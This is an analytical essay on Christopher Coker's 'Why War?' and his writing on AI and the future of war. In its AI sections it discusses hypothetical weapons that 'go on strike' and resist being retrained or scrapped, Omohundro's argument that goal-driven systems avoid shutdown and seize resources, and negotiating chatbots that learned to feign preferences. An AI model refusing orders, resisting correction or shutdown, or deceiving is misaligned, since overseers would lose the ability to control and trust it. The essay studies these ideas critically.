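# Christopher Coker's "Why War?" (2021) and whether AI will change war's human nature

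## Coker's explanation of why humans make war

Christopher Coker (1953–2023) was a British professor of international relations. In *Why War?* (2021), he argues that war has lasted so long because it is a human activity that has evolutionary roots and is sustained by culture. The last chapter considers whether gene-editing, robots and artificial intelligence could take war out of human hands. The letters that Albert Einstein and Sigmund Freud published in 1933 and a 2024 history by Richard Overy are also titled *Why War?*.

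Coker spent much of his childhood in Africa, where his father was a banker. He read history at Cambridge, took a doctorate at Oxford and began teaching at the London School of Economics (LSE) in 1982, according to the *Daily Telegraph* obituary that his old school reprinted as *Professor Christopher Coker (1966-1972)*. He went on to write more than twenty books. He retired from his chair in 2019 but stayed on as co-director of LSE IDEAS, the school's foreign policy think tank, and he lectured regularly at defence colleges in Europe, Asia and the United States. Stratagem's memorial essay *Christopher Coker* traces his interest in war to the stories of parents and grandparents who had fought in the two world wars. It calls him a phenomenologist of war, someone who studies war as people experience it, and places him closer to the artist or philosopher than to the usual scholar of international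 relations. His arguments fit that description, since he is as likely to cite Homer or a Hollywood film as a study of chimpanzees.

Much of the book's argument had already appeared in a shorter article, *Still 'the human thing'?* (Coker 2018), which grew out of a lecture Coker gave at Aberystwyth in November 2017. The article addresses the four questions that later became the book's first four chapters.

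### "The human thing"

The phrase "the human thing" comes from Thucydides, the Greek historian of the Peloponnesian War, who in Coker's rendering called war *to anthropon*. Coker uses it to claim both that only humans wage war and that war shows what humans are. In his 2018 article, he wrote that war "throws a light on what we still call 'human nature'". The book puts this second claim more strongly: "War is what makes us human". Malcolm Murfett, in his *Literary Review* piece *The Human Thing*, took this close connection between humans and war to be the essence of the book's argument.

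Writers on war usually separate its nature from its character. The nature of war is whatever holds in every war, such as violence, passion and political purpose. The character of war is how people fight in a given period, including their weapons, organisation and tactics. A Greek phalanx and a squadron of drones differ enormously in character, but someone who believes war has a constant nature will say they belong to the same activity. Coker concedes at the start of his article that the character of war may be changing faster than most people imagine. Calling war "the human thing" is a claim about its nature, so a new weapon, however strange, would refute it only by removing the human element.

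### Tinbergen's four questions, and what Coker did to them

To explain why war persists, Coker borrowed a scheme from Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch biologist who studied animal behaviour. In his 1963 paper "On Aims and Methods of Ethology", Tinbergen argued that a full biological account of any behaviour must answer four questions: what causes it, what its survival value is, how it evolved, and how it develops in the individual (ontogeny). Julian Huxley had already named the first three as the major problems of biology, and Tinbergen added the fourth (*Tinbergen's fourth question, ontogeny*, 2010).

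Birdsong shows how the four questions fit together. A male songbird sings in spring because the longer days raise his hormone levels, and the hormones act on the parts of his brain that control song (causation). Singing keeps rivals off his territory and attracts a mate (survival value). His song descends from the songs of ancestral species (evolution), and as a young bird he had to hear adults sing and then practise before he could do it himself (ontogeny). These answers are compatible, so finding the hormone does not rule out that the song helps him attract a mate.

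In his version of Tinbergen's four questions, Coker asks about a behaviour's origins, mechanisms, ontogeny and function. Origins correspond to Tinbergen's evolution, and function, at least as Coker first defines it, corresponds to survival value. Coker uses "mechanisms" and "ontogeny" differently from Tinbergen.

Coker's use of "ontogeny" departs furthest from Tinbergen's. Tinbergen defined it as a change in the machinery of behaviour during development (quoted in Taborsky 2014), meaning the development of a single animal. Coker glosses the word as "historical evolution across time" and writes about tribes turning into states and slings replacing bows, so the life of one soldier couldn't answer his version of the question. Applied to war, Tinbergen's question would be how a child grows into an adult who can kill strangers on command. The book has no chapter on this, though Coker does recall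 his own toy soldiers, war games and school cadet force.

Coker also uses "mechanisms" differently from Tinbergen, who meant the immediate causes of behaviour, such as hormones, nerves and stimuli. Coker's mechanisms are mostly literature, history, theology and philosophy, and above all the myths that all four can produce. He does give them some biological basis. He cites research at Princeton in which the same parts of the brain became active in a storyteller and a listener at once, and he holds that natural selection gave humans their appetite for stories. Stories are unusual immediate causes, though. A story can lead a man to enlist, but it also passes from person to person for centuries, and in songbirds that kind of learning from elders belongs to ontogeny. Coker has in effect moved this learning into mechanisms and used ontogeny to cover history instead.

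As biology, this misuses Tinbergen, but it becomes more coherent if the thing that develops is war itself, with its own life history, rather than the person who fights. Coker does not spell this out, but it fits his fourth answer, in which war also has its own fitness.

### The book's four answers

In *Reflections on War*, a review for Wavell Room, the former British Army officer Ed Wyatt summarises the first chapter's account of war's origins. Humans are biologically primed for violence, and intelligence, complex social organisation and toolmaking give them an aptitude for war. Aggression alone would not be enough, because war would be impossible, Coker writes, "if we were not willing to make sacrifices for each other". The peace campaigner David Swanson, who quotes this line, doubts that it describes drone pilots or defence ministers (Swanson, 2022). The 2018 article adds that war is possible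 because trust within groups lets humans cooperate better than any other species, and hard to get rid of because they cannot read the intentions of outsiders.

"Humans are inescapably violent," Coker writes, and "there are limits to how far we can put our origins behind us". The peace historian van den Dungen (2022), in *Book Review*, criticised both statements. Coker also takes one side in a continuing dispute by dating war back hundreds of thousands of years. Glowacki (2024), in *The controversial origins of war and peace*, explains that some researchers trace war as far back as the last common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos, while others think it arose mainly with settled life and farming.

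The second chapter is about culture. Coker argues that stories of glory and heroes invite imitation. Wavell Room's reviewer found this argument particularly compelling, and asked where a boy raised in peaceful Western Europe would come across the idea of war and its thrill, if not in something like a war film. Coker suggests that disguising war also helps drive it. He observes that most painters of battle never saw one, so their pictures showed no anger or even sympathy for the victims, and that euphemisms such as "the Fallen" still numb people to death.

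Coker's answer on ontogeny is "Animals have only biology; we have a history." Two chimpanzee groups may fight over a fruit tree, but they will not fight because of what one side's great-grandparents did to the other's. Humans do this constantly, and the argument holds whether the grievance is real or invented. The chapter also discusses the evolution of weapons at length, which Wyatt thought a digression. The discussion does at least provide evidence for the distinction between war's nature and its character, since in his reading it shows technology changing how war is conducted without reducing the human propensity for it.

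In the last of the four chapters, on functions, Coker says that war gives people a setting in which to gain status and satisfy psychological needs. He then offers what he calls an iron rule, or the nearest thing to one that the history of war allows. War keeps outgrowing the historical circumstances that produced it because it can exploit people's unchanging passions, emotional needs and search for meaning. "War has always been an affair of the heart," he writes, and it might stop functioning only if human nature changed.

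### Dying for territory

In the 2018 article, Coker asks all four questions about a single feature of war, humans' willingness to die defending their territory.

Coker begins his account of war's origins with migration. Early humans spread across the world partly to find resources they would not have to defend, and he says war began when there was nowhere left to flee. He draws on the biologist Edward O. Wilson to argue that defending a resource became thinkable only once it saved more energy than was lost through injury and death. He also takes from Montesquieu the idea that war proper started with the weak, when some group of victims first organised resistance. A group that can organise the defence of its own land can also organise a raid on someone else's. The land people defended provided food, but it also held the homes of their ancestors and the local spirits and gods.

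Coker illustrates the mechanisms with Edward Thomas, the English poet who enlisted at thirty-seven and died in France in 1917. Asked why he had joined up, Thomas knelt, scooped up a handful of English soil and replied, "literally for this". The soil had no value as a resource. Coker argues that by the early twentieth century Romanticism and nationalism had transformed the old impulse to defend territory, which had "gone ideational". He compares Thomas with the veteran in Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*, who went to war for an England that consisted almost entirely of Shakespeare's plays. Coker warns against confusing this mechanism with the origin of war. Homer made war attractive to Greeks who were already waging it, and nobody can claim that they went to war only after reading him.

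Its ontogeny is the history of the nation-state Thomas was fighting for. Coker uses another of Wilson's ideas, hypertrophy, the outsized growth of an existing structure, to explain nationalism as an enlarged form of tribalism. A tribe holds together largely through kinship. A nation extends that feeling to millions of people who will never meet, and sustains it with flags, rituals, sacred stories and a language that marks outsiders.

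At the fourth question Coker switches from Thomas to the suicide bomber, but his answer is easy to extend to Thomas. Coker says that a citizen can find meaning in his own death, and that another who sees the sacrifice can find her faith in life restored. People still tell the story of Thomas and the handful of soil. The country he died for was made partly of literature, and he has become part of that literature, where later readers may come across him.

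### War as something that serves itself

Biologists explain the function of a behaviour such as territorial defence by how it helps an animal leave offspring. In *The evolutionary anthropology of war*, Glowacki, Wilson and Wrangham explain war in this way, as a strategy by which coalitions of males cooperate to get and hold the resources they need for reproduction. In his article, Coker defines function in much the same way, as a behaviour's role in reproductive success. But his answer, "The function of war is to serve itself," refers to the reproduction of war rather than of the people who fight it.

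The suicide bomber shows how this is supposed to work. Coker starts from the sociologist Rodney Stark, who argued that giving up more for a religion makes believers value it more. A martyr therefore strengthens the religion, and also gives the group a role model. Religion and the urge to emulate heroes are two of the mechanisms that keep war going, so each martyrdom helps supply the next war with people willing to fight it. Nobody has to intend this result, and it need not benefit the people involved, just as sneezing spreads a cold virus without helping the patient.

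Later in the article, Coker writes that there is "no necessary connection" between war's reproductive power, meaning its own fitness, and its contribution to human fitness. People reason the same way about memes, Richard Dawkins's word for pieces of culture that spread by copying, as genes do. The book seems to have kept the idea, because Schweitzer Online's contents list for *Why War?* shows that the chapter on functions opens with a section called "Memes: The Search for Glory".

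Coker's view that war serves only itself seems to conflict with his claim on page 19 that war "has been one of the most effective ways of improving our 'future fitness'". Swanson, who quotes the line and finds it "vaguely fascistic", reports that one of the supposed ways is interbreeding between peoples. War is said to lead to interbreeding, which raises intelligence, and this gives humans a rational reason for behaviour that looks irrational.

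The two claims are logically compatible. War's success has no necessary connection to human fitness, but the two may sometimes be connected. War might have benefited its survivors for thousands of years and then kept spreading after the benefit vanished, because glory and grievance, rather than the benefit, carry it from one generation to the next. Coker points out that humans similarly respond to "super-stimuli" such as fast food, which appeals to them more than food that would nourish them better. The concept comes from ethology, where Tinbergen found that gull chicks pecked at a painted rod more eagerly than at a model of their parent's head. A taste that once served an animal can later mislead it without weakening. Coker may mean something similar when he says that war "continues to meet our social and psychological needs", since meeting a need doesn't necessarily improve fitness.

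However, this reconciliation leaves unclear whether fitness gains explain why war persists. If war persists because it is good at getting itself repeated, then "future fitness" only describes its past effects and doesn't explain why it persists today. If the fitness gains do explain its persistence, then war has an ordinary adaptive function, like the one Glowacki and colleagues propose, and "serves itself" is only a striking phrase. Coker seems to hold both views. He denies that war is functional in the manner of Émile Durkheim, the sociologist who explained customs by what they do for social cohesion, but a few lines later he says that suicide bombers are good for the group. The idea that war serves itself is the more interesting view, and it explains why societies keep fighting wars that ruin them, which the other cannot. It is also harder to test, since almost any war would count as evidence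 that war gets itself repeated.

### Why ants and chimpanzees do not count, and why no war is inevitable

Coker rejects the claim that animals wage war, though ants fight in masses and male chimpanzees patrol their borders and kill their neighbours. In the 2018 article he says that only humans wage war in the way they do, and that "this makes all the difference". He explains the difference in an interview from about 2014, *Christopher Coker on Prospects for a Great Power War*, where he calls human violence "performative". People evaluate past strategies, argue over whether a war was wise, and draw inspiration from Hannibal taking elephants over the Alps. Chimpanzees are also highly aggressive, but they remain in what he calls an evolutionary rut. The 2018 article doesn't discuss ants separately, though the line about animals having biology and no history would cover them.

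Coker's claim that only humans wage war depends largely on his definition of war, which includes stories, memory and judgement. The definition is reasonable, since most of his theory is about those things, but it makes the claim less of a discovery than it sounds. The anthropologist R. Brian Ferguson, in *Born to Live*, defines war as organised, potentially lethal violence against members of another group, and on that definition he has no doubt that chimpanzees can make war and sometimes have.

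The same emphasis on culture keeps Coker from determinism. Humans may have a hard-wired predisposition to violence, he writes, but their behaviour responds to reward, and they can talk themselves out of war by telling different stories from the "homicidal classics", Tom Stoppard's name for books like the *Iliad*. In the same article, Coker uses the phrase "biology is not destiny" in a passage about women, whose history shows that genes alone do not determine who fights. He reports that women could hunt with spear-throwers about as well as men could, but the bow needed more upper-body strength, and with it war became a male activity. Later technology has loosened the restriction, and women in the United States have had the right to serve in combat since 2016.

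Coker thought that particular wars could be avoided. In the interview he gave the United States and China a fifty-fifty chance of avoiding war, and he thought 1914 might have gone differently if statesmen had done more to prevent war. Glowacki and colleagues give this view some support. They find no single instinct for war, only evolved dispositions that respond to circumstances, such as xenophobia and a readiness to make sacrifices for one's own group.

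Coker is less clear about whether war as a whole will ever end. His earlier book *Can War Be Eliminated?* answers no, according to *Book Review* (2014), a notice on the blog Prototypo. *Why War?* says early on that "we will never escape war", but near the end it answers the question of whether war will ever stop with "Perhaps, one day". In the interview, he said that war will end only when it has exhausted its evolutionary possibilities, and Hurst's *Why War?* (2021), the publisher's description, gives this as the book's conclusion. He never says how anyone would recognise that moment. The *Telegraph* obituary took him to mean the end of the evolutionary road for human beings themselves. The iron rule suggests a less final possibility, that human nature could change and leave war with nothing to exploit. By 2017 Coker was already asking whether machines might bring about such a change.

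## Coker on AI as an agent of war or the end of it, 2017 to 2021

The Aberystwyth lecture series honours Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, so Coker started his 2018 article from Waltz's best-known book. In *Man, the State and War* (1959), Waltz sorted explanations of war into three "images", or places to look for its causes. These are human nature, the way states are organised internally, and the system of states, which has no government above it to stop one state from attacking another.

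Coker complains that Waltz's picture of human nature never moved on from 1959, when people still thought only humans could play chess, fly a plane or compose music. He also thinks Waltz believed to the end of his life that people's fate depends mostly on their relations with each other and hardly at all on their relations with technology. Coker then asks whether AI should count as a fourth image. "If we may still need war," he adds, "will war still need us?"

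A new weapon can make war more likely without being a fourth image, because it may act through causes already on Waltz's list. For example, a missile that cuts a government's warning time from hours to minutes makes states more afraid of each other, but Waltz's system of states already covers that. AI would be a fourth image only if machines could start or sustain a war for reasons that don't trace back to people or states. Whether they could depends on what kind of agency they have.

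### Two kinds of agency

Coker takes one sense of agency from Bruno Latour, a French sociologist who studied how people and things act together. For Latour, a thing has agency if it makes something possible or impossible. A hammer has agency, even without intentions, because a person can't drive in a nail without it.

Horses are Coker's best example from war. A horse delivered roughly seven times the power of a man, and the German army mobilised 2.7 million horses in the Second World War, up from 1.8 million in the First. The German invasion of Russia is hard to explain without its horses, but the horses did not intend it. Coker concludes that neither horses nor machines are intentional agents in the way people are, though both have greatly extended what humans can do.

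Technology can also restrict what an individual human can do. Coker describes systems that track drone pilots' brain rhythms, heart rate and eye movements, so that control can pass to someone else if a pilot seems too stressed. The monitoring equipment has a good deal of agency in Latour's sense, though it has no aims of its own.

The other sense of agency is acting on one's own intentions. Here Coker draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who warned against mistaking competence for comprehension. A smart lift can work out an efficient route and adjust its speed to keep passengers comfortable without understanding what a passenger is. An autonomous weapon might likewise find and hit a tank without understanding what a war is.

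*War and the coming of Artificial Intelligence*, a note from the Torino World Affairs Institute (T.wai) that closely follows Coker's article in places, distinguishes "actors" from "agents". Machines act, but they have no innate desire to keep existing, and they don't ask what a conflict is about or whether it is worth dying for. Those questions matter a great deal to Coker's theory of war. Edward Thomas could explain why he enlisted by pointing to a handful of soil, but a drone has no comparable reason to fight.

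AI is therefore already an agent of war in Latour's sense, but so were the horse and the bow. By Coker's account, AI was not an agent of war in the intentional sense in 2018. He never directly answers his question about the fourth image, but his argument implies that the answer was "not yet".

### The case for ethical robots

The International Committee of the Red Cross and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots have pressed for "meaningful human control" over weapons. Coker explains the phrase as a manual override switch. People keep control when they take ultimate responsibility for what they do and don't leave the choice of targets to a computer.

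Coker also gives the opposing case at length. The roboticist Ronald Arkin wrote that "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain". He lists the kinds of weakness Arkin meant: soldiers take revenge after heavy losses, dehumanise enemies of another race, go into battle badly trained or with unclear orders, and sometimes enjoy killing. They are also prone to "scenario fulfilment", bending new information to fit what they already expect. US Navy investigators used this term in 1988 after the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

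Coker says a robot would have no friends to avenge and no fear for its life, and that it might have better sensors and could process information faster than a person. He says the US military has been trying since 2007 to build a kind of conscience into robots. In *The future of war*, a *Spectator* article, Coker (2018) adds that it would be safe to surrender to such a machine, and recalls that some Iraqi soldiers surrendered to an unarmed robot vehicle in the first Gulf War.

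But Coker suspects that much of this is wishful thinking. A robot's ethics will be only as good as the program its makers give it, and in the *Spectator* he points out that this depends on whether the programmer is "you or the Russians". Arkin also tends to compare soldiers at their worst with machines that work as intended. Machines will have their own failures. One, described in T.wai's note, is that a robot would take the same decision over and over again. If a frightened soldier mistakes a farmer's shovel for a rifle, the soldier next to him may not, but a thousand robots running the same program may all make the mistake.

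In the near term, Coker worried mainly about the authority people give to machines. He wrote that a machine doesn't have to be clever to be dangerous if people give it the power to make life-or-death decisions. He thought the real danger might lie in handing more and more of these decisions to machines much less intelligent than people.

This worry fits poorly with what he wrote a year later. Coker (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of War*, argued that war will remain "the human thing" until machines gain self-consciousness. In an interview the same year, *Will War still need us?* (University of Oxford, 2019), he explained why humans are likely to keep control and agency in future wars even as machines become able to make life-and-death decisions. But people can lose control of a war to machines that have no consciousness. This would happen if officers approved targets faster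 than they could examine them, or if two automated defence systems responded to each other before anyone could intervene. Such a war would still be human in that only humans had reasons for it, but they would no longer be running it. Kenneth Payne's *Strategy, Evolution, and War* sets a much lower threshold than Coker for AI to transform war's nature, arguing that it will do so by changing the psychology behind decisions about violence.

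### If the machines wake up

Coker was unsure when machines would think for themselves, or whether they ever would. In *The Coming of ‘Killer Robots’* (2013), he bet that it would happen within thirty years, possibly sooner. By 2018 he called it "a long way off" and noted that some scientists believed it would never happen. He said it was uncertain because nobody yet knows what consciousness is.

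Coker calls the moment when machines become self-conscious the Singularity. Other writers mostly use the word for runaway growth in machine intelligence, which could happen without self-consciousness, since a system might far surpass humans at planning without having any experiences. Borrowing the language of Brexit, Coker asks whether the Singularity will be soft or hard. In a soft one, humans and machines would coexist and come to depend on each other in ways nobody can yet imagine. He cites the psychologist Steven Pinker, who sees no reason why a superintelligent computer would be a psychopath, since psychopaths are a product of natural selection and the computer would not be.

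Coker is most depressed by the prospect that machines will copy people. They might observe that war is what humans do and conclude that they should help humans do it better. As a warning sign, he cites a Facebook algorithm that, he says, began to lie after observing its users. He probably means Facebook's 2017 experiment with negotiating chatbots, some of which pretended to want an item so that they could later appear to concede it. If so, the example is weaker than he suggests, because although the chatbots did learn from human conversations, the researchers said the deception came from the chatbots' pursuit of their negotiating goals.

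Still, Coker's theory gives him a better argument for the copying scenario. He holds that war spreads through stories, and language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including the *Iliad* and many war novels. A machine could learn the cultural side of war this way without sharing war's biological origins. It would then help continue a human practice, so even this scenario wouldn't clearly make AI a fourth image.

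### The machine strike

Coker's most original suggestion comes from *The Eerie Silence* (2010), in which the physicist Paul Davies discusses why nobody has detected signals from an alien civilisation. In Coker's retelling, distance and radiation make space travel practical only for robots. An old civilisation sends out robots that develop a superintelligence over thousands of years. The robots lose interest in physical space, which attracts biological creatures, and prefer to explore their own minds. They may now be parked somewhere very remote, proving ever more subtle mathematical theorems.

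Coker writes that our killer machines "may simply go on strike and take us out of the war business". There would then be no fourth image. Humans would lose a good deal of agency, but they might escape the security dilemma, in which states that can't read each other's intentions arm for their own safety and so frighten other states. His 2013 article on killer robots opened with the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn, for which the ideal worker was a machine that "never goes on strike".

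Going on strike would take far more autonomy than an autonomous weapon needs. A missile that picks its own target is autonomous in the usual military sense, but it can't decide that it would rather do mathematics and refuse to fly. In the 2013 article, Coker set a higher standard for autonomy, which included self-repair, self-improvement and self-reproduction. Even a machine with those abilities wouldn't go on strike unless it also had preferences that conflicted with its orders.

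Even if machines do come to have such preferences, being very intelligent wouldn't necessarily make them lose interest in the physical world. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. A machine whose only goal is to win at chess can't win if someone switches it off, and it will probably play better with more computing power. It therefore has reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire more computers, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument and added that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a superintelligence could have almost any goal.

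This also answers much of Pinker's reassurance, because the machine needs no primate urge to dominate. It is a particular problem for Davies's contented mathematicians, since a machine interested in pure mathematics would be peaceful only if it did not seek more computing power. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an AI whose only task is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and which converts the solar system into computing hardware to do it.

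Omohundro's argument is strongest for a machine that pursues an open-ended goal as hard as it can. A machine built to prove one theorem and then stop has much less reason to seize anything. Coker's view that war began when there was nowhere left to flee also gives his suggestion some support, since a machine that could live in deep space would always have somewhere to go. But the weapons in his scenario would start out on Earth, where they would use electricity and chips that people also want, and where people could turn them off. Davies's story is also a poor guide to how machines usually behave, because he imagined machines that keep quiet in order to explain silence.

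An army whose drones stopped fighting would respond by retraining or scrapping them and buying a more obedient model. The machines could keep up the strike only if they could prevent this, and humans would then face a powerful group that had stopped taking orders. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* analyses this kind of conflict with a bargaining model. Because war harms both sides, they can usually find a deal that both prefer to fighting, and they fight when they misjudge each other or can't trust each other to keep the deal. Goldstein argues that both problems are especially likely between humans and AI, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. A strike could therefore lead to war even if the machines had no interest in fighting.

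### Would people stop fighting?

Even a complete and peaceful strike would remove only the machines from war. People fought for thousands of years without autonomous weapons, and they would still have the older weapons. Coker's theory predicts that people would use them, since the strike would not change the passions and grievances that he says keep war going. The security dilemma would also remain because, as Coker says in the same article, any tool in another person's hands can become a weapon.

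The timing could make things worse. If one country's machines stopped a week before its rival's, the rival would have a strong reason to attack during that week.

The strike would end war only if people could not fight on their own. They might have become so dependent on machines that they no longer knew how to fight, though they could presumably relearn. Or the machines might actively prevent people from fighting, but policing humanity would require a continuing interest in human affairs and a lot of power over them.

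A strike by the machines might help end a war already under way. Paul Scharre, who writes on military AI, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that, politically, people will probably have to suffer and die for wars to end. If he is right, a war fought entirely by machines could drag on, since neither public would suffer much. A strike would force governments to send people again or make peace. Some would make peace, but for the same reason as many governments before them, and nothing would stop them from starting another war later.

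### The closing chapter of *Why War?*

*Why War?* (2021) returns to these questions in its last chapter. Hurst writes that the chapter looks at a "post-human future" and assesses how far gene-editing, robotics and AI will "de-centre human agency". Van den Dungen, in his *Book Review*, thought it the most interesting chapter. He also noticed that the book never refers to *Man, the State and War*, so Coker seems to have dropped the framework he had built his lecture on.

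Coker raises AI well before the last chapter. On page 27 he asks, "Will artificial intelligence take war out of our hands?" A few pages later, in a passage that Swanson (2022) quotes, he suggests that the "right" to be killed only by a fellow human "may be the most basic of human rights that we claim for ourselves". He says this holds even if the human is launching a missile from thousands of miles away, so the right depends on a person making the decision to kill.

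Coker's quotation marks around "right" suggest he had some reservations about it, and there are good grounds for them. Landmines have killed people for generations without anyone choosing the victim. And if Arkin is correct, a villager might be safer with a robot overhead than with a frightened nineteen-year-old, and could reasonably prefer the robot. The best argument for the right is about responsibility, since a human can refuse to kill or stand trial for killing, and a machine can do neither in any meaningful way.

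By the iron rule that Wavell Room quotes, only a change in human nature could make war dysfunctional. Of the three technologies Hurst describes, robots and AI could take people off the battlefield without changing human nature, while gene-editing could in principle change it directly. In the 2018 article, Coker calls this "automated evolution", meaning evolution that people direct towards a purpose. He lists it as one of three ways of becoming post-human, along with humans merging with machines and being displaced by a higher intelligence.

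However, gene-editing might just as easily produce better soldiers. Coker reports that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, plans to improve soldiers' performance with drugs, brain implants and changes to the body. A country that edited the aggression out of its citizens would be taking a serious risk unless its rivals did the same, so the security dilemma would apply to genes as well as weapons. It is also unclear whether Coker thought of war as a condition to cure. LSE IDEAS introduced his May 2021 talk on the book with the claim that war is a pathology people could recognise and abolish, but he had spent years arguing against that view.

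Another difficulty is that the iron rule depends on passions and needs that Coker calls "unchanging". In 2018 he had approvingly quoted the philosopher Richard Rorty, who denied that there is anything unchangeable called "the human" and thought of humanity as an open-ended project. If Rorty is right, human nature is always changing, and one would expect war to have lost its hold already. Coker could plausibly reply that a few passions have stayed the same while much else has changed, but then he needs to specify which changes would be enough to end war, which he doesn't do when he writes "Perhaps, one day".

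### When would war have exhausted its possibilities?

Coker comes nearest to an answer in his claim that war must exhaust its evolutionary possibilities before it ends, which he had made since at least 2014. The publisher's description of his earlier book, *Can War be Eliminated?* (Polity Press, 2014), calls the claim an "inconvenient truth". Jain (2015), in a piece also titled *Can War be Eliminated?*, quotes a similar line from the book's conclusion, that humans are likely to remain in the war business until war reaches "an evolutionary dead-end". Coker attributed the claim to "a crude Darwinian principle" in the *Spectator* in 2018, and Hurst gives it as the conclusion of *Why War?* in 2021.

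Coker's wording hardly changed in seven years, though his evidence did. In the *Spectator* he argued that war had evolved faster in the past twenty years than perhaps ever before, spreading into space and cyberspace. He mentioned China's destruction of one of its own satellites in 2007, and hybrid warfare, in which states use mercenaries and paramilitaries instead of mass armies. These examples are decent evidence that war still had possibilities left, but they don't show how anyone could recognise the last one.

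Biology offers little support for this idea. Species don't usually die out because they have run out of possible forms. Horseshoe crabs have survived for hundreds of millions of years with roughly the same shape, while the large dinosaurs died out because their environment changed suddenly. War could likewise continue without evolving further, or end while many new ways to fight were still possible. Henry Jones, a lecturer in law, reviewed the 2014 book for *Global Policy*. He found Coker's use of biology unconvincing and complained that Coker never defines war.

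The missing definition matters when Coker answers the view that people could give up war. The political scientist John Mueller had compared war to slavery and duelling, which people once took for granted and then gave up. According to Jain, Coker replied that both had only changed form, with slavery becoming bonded labour and duels becoming court cases. The point about bonded labour is fair. But if a lawsuit counts as a surviving form of the duel, then a trade dispute or a football match could count as one of war, and war could never run out of possibilities.

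A stricter test would count only organised, lethal violence between groups. By this test, war would have exhausted its possibilities if such violence stopped for several generations while people still had weapons and quarrels, and no new kind of organised killing replaced it. The strike by machines that Coker imagines would fail this test if people went back to their rifles, because it would end only the newest branch of war's evolution.

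## How reviewers responded, 2021 to 2023

Reviewers argued mainly about what *Why War?* says about human beings, and wrote little about its closing questions on machines. Two of the critics come from the peace movement. Peter van den Dungen, of the Bertha von Suttner Peace Institute in The Hague, published his *Book Review* in the journal *Medicine, Conflict and Survival*, and the anti-war organisation World BEYOND War republished it in January 2022. Three days later the same organisation ran a piece by its co-founder, David Swanson, who was preparing to argue in a debate that war can never be justified. Both men were likely to dislike a book that says humans will never escape war, but most of their objections don't depend on pacifism.

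Other reviewers were kinder. Murfett called the book "magnificently researched" and said it had impressed and depressed him equally. Ed Wyatt, writing for Wavell Room, found the argument cogent and convincing, though he wondered whether Coker had written some lines to be quoted. The Strategy Bridge's reviewer called the book an "impressive synthesis" of subjects Coker had covered at greater length elsewhere. Thomas C. Walker also reviewed it in the *Journal of Political & Military Sociology* in April 2022.

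Hurst also prints endorsements from four academics. Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so these carry less weight than reviews, but they show what sympathetic readers valued. Richard Ned Lebow, a theorist of international politics, liked the attack on Steven Pinker and others who think humankind is leaving war behind. Kenneth Payne praised the argument that humans are "inescapably violent". Matthew Ford called the book sophisticated, and the anthropologist Christopher Boehm admired its treatment of the disagreement between Hobbes and Rousseau over whether people without a state live in violence or in peace.

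### The state, the arms trade and peace research

Van den Dungen mainly complains that Coker looks for the causes of war in the individual and ignores the state and the weakness of international government. He finds this odd in a professor of international relations. He also suggests that Coker should have chosen Jan Tinbergen instead of his brother Niko. Jan shared the first Nobel prize in economics, advised the League of Nations and argued for world government, but Coker never mentions him. Coker doesn't discuss arms manufacturers either. The word "peace" hardly appears in the book's bibliography of about 350 titles, except in the title of Tolstoy's novel.

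Coker knew the theories he left out, since he had built his 2018 article around Waltz. He could reply that he and van den Dungen are explaining different things. Arms companies may help explain a particular modern war, but they can't explain why Greek cities fought each other. Coker was asking why war has survived in so many kinds of society, so he had good reason to concentrate on what those societies share.

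But that reply has a weakness, which Waltz had pointed out in 1959. If human nature caused the war of 1914, it also caused the peace of 1910. Something that stays the same can't explain why war breaks out in one year rather than another, or why France and Germany fought three wars in seventy years and then stopped. Van den Dungen partly credits the European Union for the peace between them, and sees the EU as the partial fulfilment of centuries-old peace schemes. That explanation doesn't obviously fit under any of Coker's four questions.

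Vested interests would have been easier to include. If war lasts because wars tend to lead to more wars, the arms trade is an obvious example. Arms companies profit from war and can spend some of the money persuading governments to prepare for the next one.

Governments also influence which stories people hear. Van den Dungen recalls that the BBC refused to broadcast *The War Game*, a film it had commissioned about a nuclear attack. In February 2003 the United Nations covered up a tapestry of Picasso's *Guernica* in its New York building when the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, came to argue for war with Iraq. Coker mentions *Guernica* but leaves out this episode. It belongs in his theory, because if stories and pictures keep war going, the people who decide which ones the public sees must matter too.

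### Inevitable or beneficial?

Swanson accuses Coker of mixing up two claims, that war is inevitable and that war is good for people. Either could be true without the other, and Swanson thinks both are false. As Swanson reads him, Coker argues that war brings an evolutionary benefit and then treats that benefit as proof that war will continue.

Swanson argues that war is not inevitable, since anyone can trace the choices that led to a war and see how people might have chosen differently. He adds that whole societies have done without war for long periods. His best argument is that no country needs a draft to make people eat, sleep or fall in love, but many have threatened their citizens with prison or death to make them fight.

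Coker's 2018 article kept the two claims separate by distinguishing war's own fitness from that of human beings. The book's line about "future fitness" makes that distinction less clear, so Swanson's criticism applies better to the book than to the article.

Conscription is compatible with Coker's argument, which doesn't require everyone to want to fight. He wrote of a predisposition that responds to reward, and a minority of willing people can start a war that the rest have to join. Wyatt notes that the book reports falling enthusiasm for military service in many populations, and he concludes that its argument is not deterministic.

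Still, conscription is awkward for Coker's claim that war "has always been an affair of the heart". Wyatt, who admires Coker's chapter on culture, concedes that many soldiers past and present did not volunteer. He suggests that culture works on conscripts indirectly. In Russia, recent big-budget films about the Second World War remind viewers that the state is legitimate, and perhaps that conscription is too. That seems plausible, but it makes the state an important part of the explanation, as van den Dungen wanted.

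### Could people tell different stories?

Van den Dungen agrees with Coker that euphemisms and heroic paintings help to drive war, but complains that Coker seems reluctant to admit that people can change them. Five hundred years ago, humanists such as Erasmus and Juan Luis Vives were already calling for a different kind of education, with different heroes. Coker writes that artists did not begin to paint scenes that should have discouraged recruits until the First World War. Van den Dungen offers a counterexample in Vasily Vereshchagin, a Russian painter who became a soldier to learn about war at first hand and died on a battleship in the Russo-Japanese War. Several countries forbade their soldiers to visit his exhibitions.

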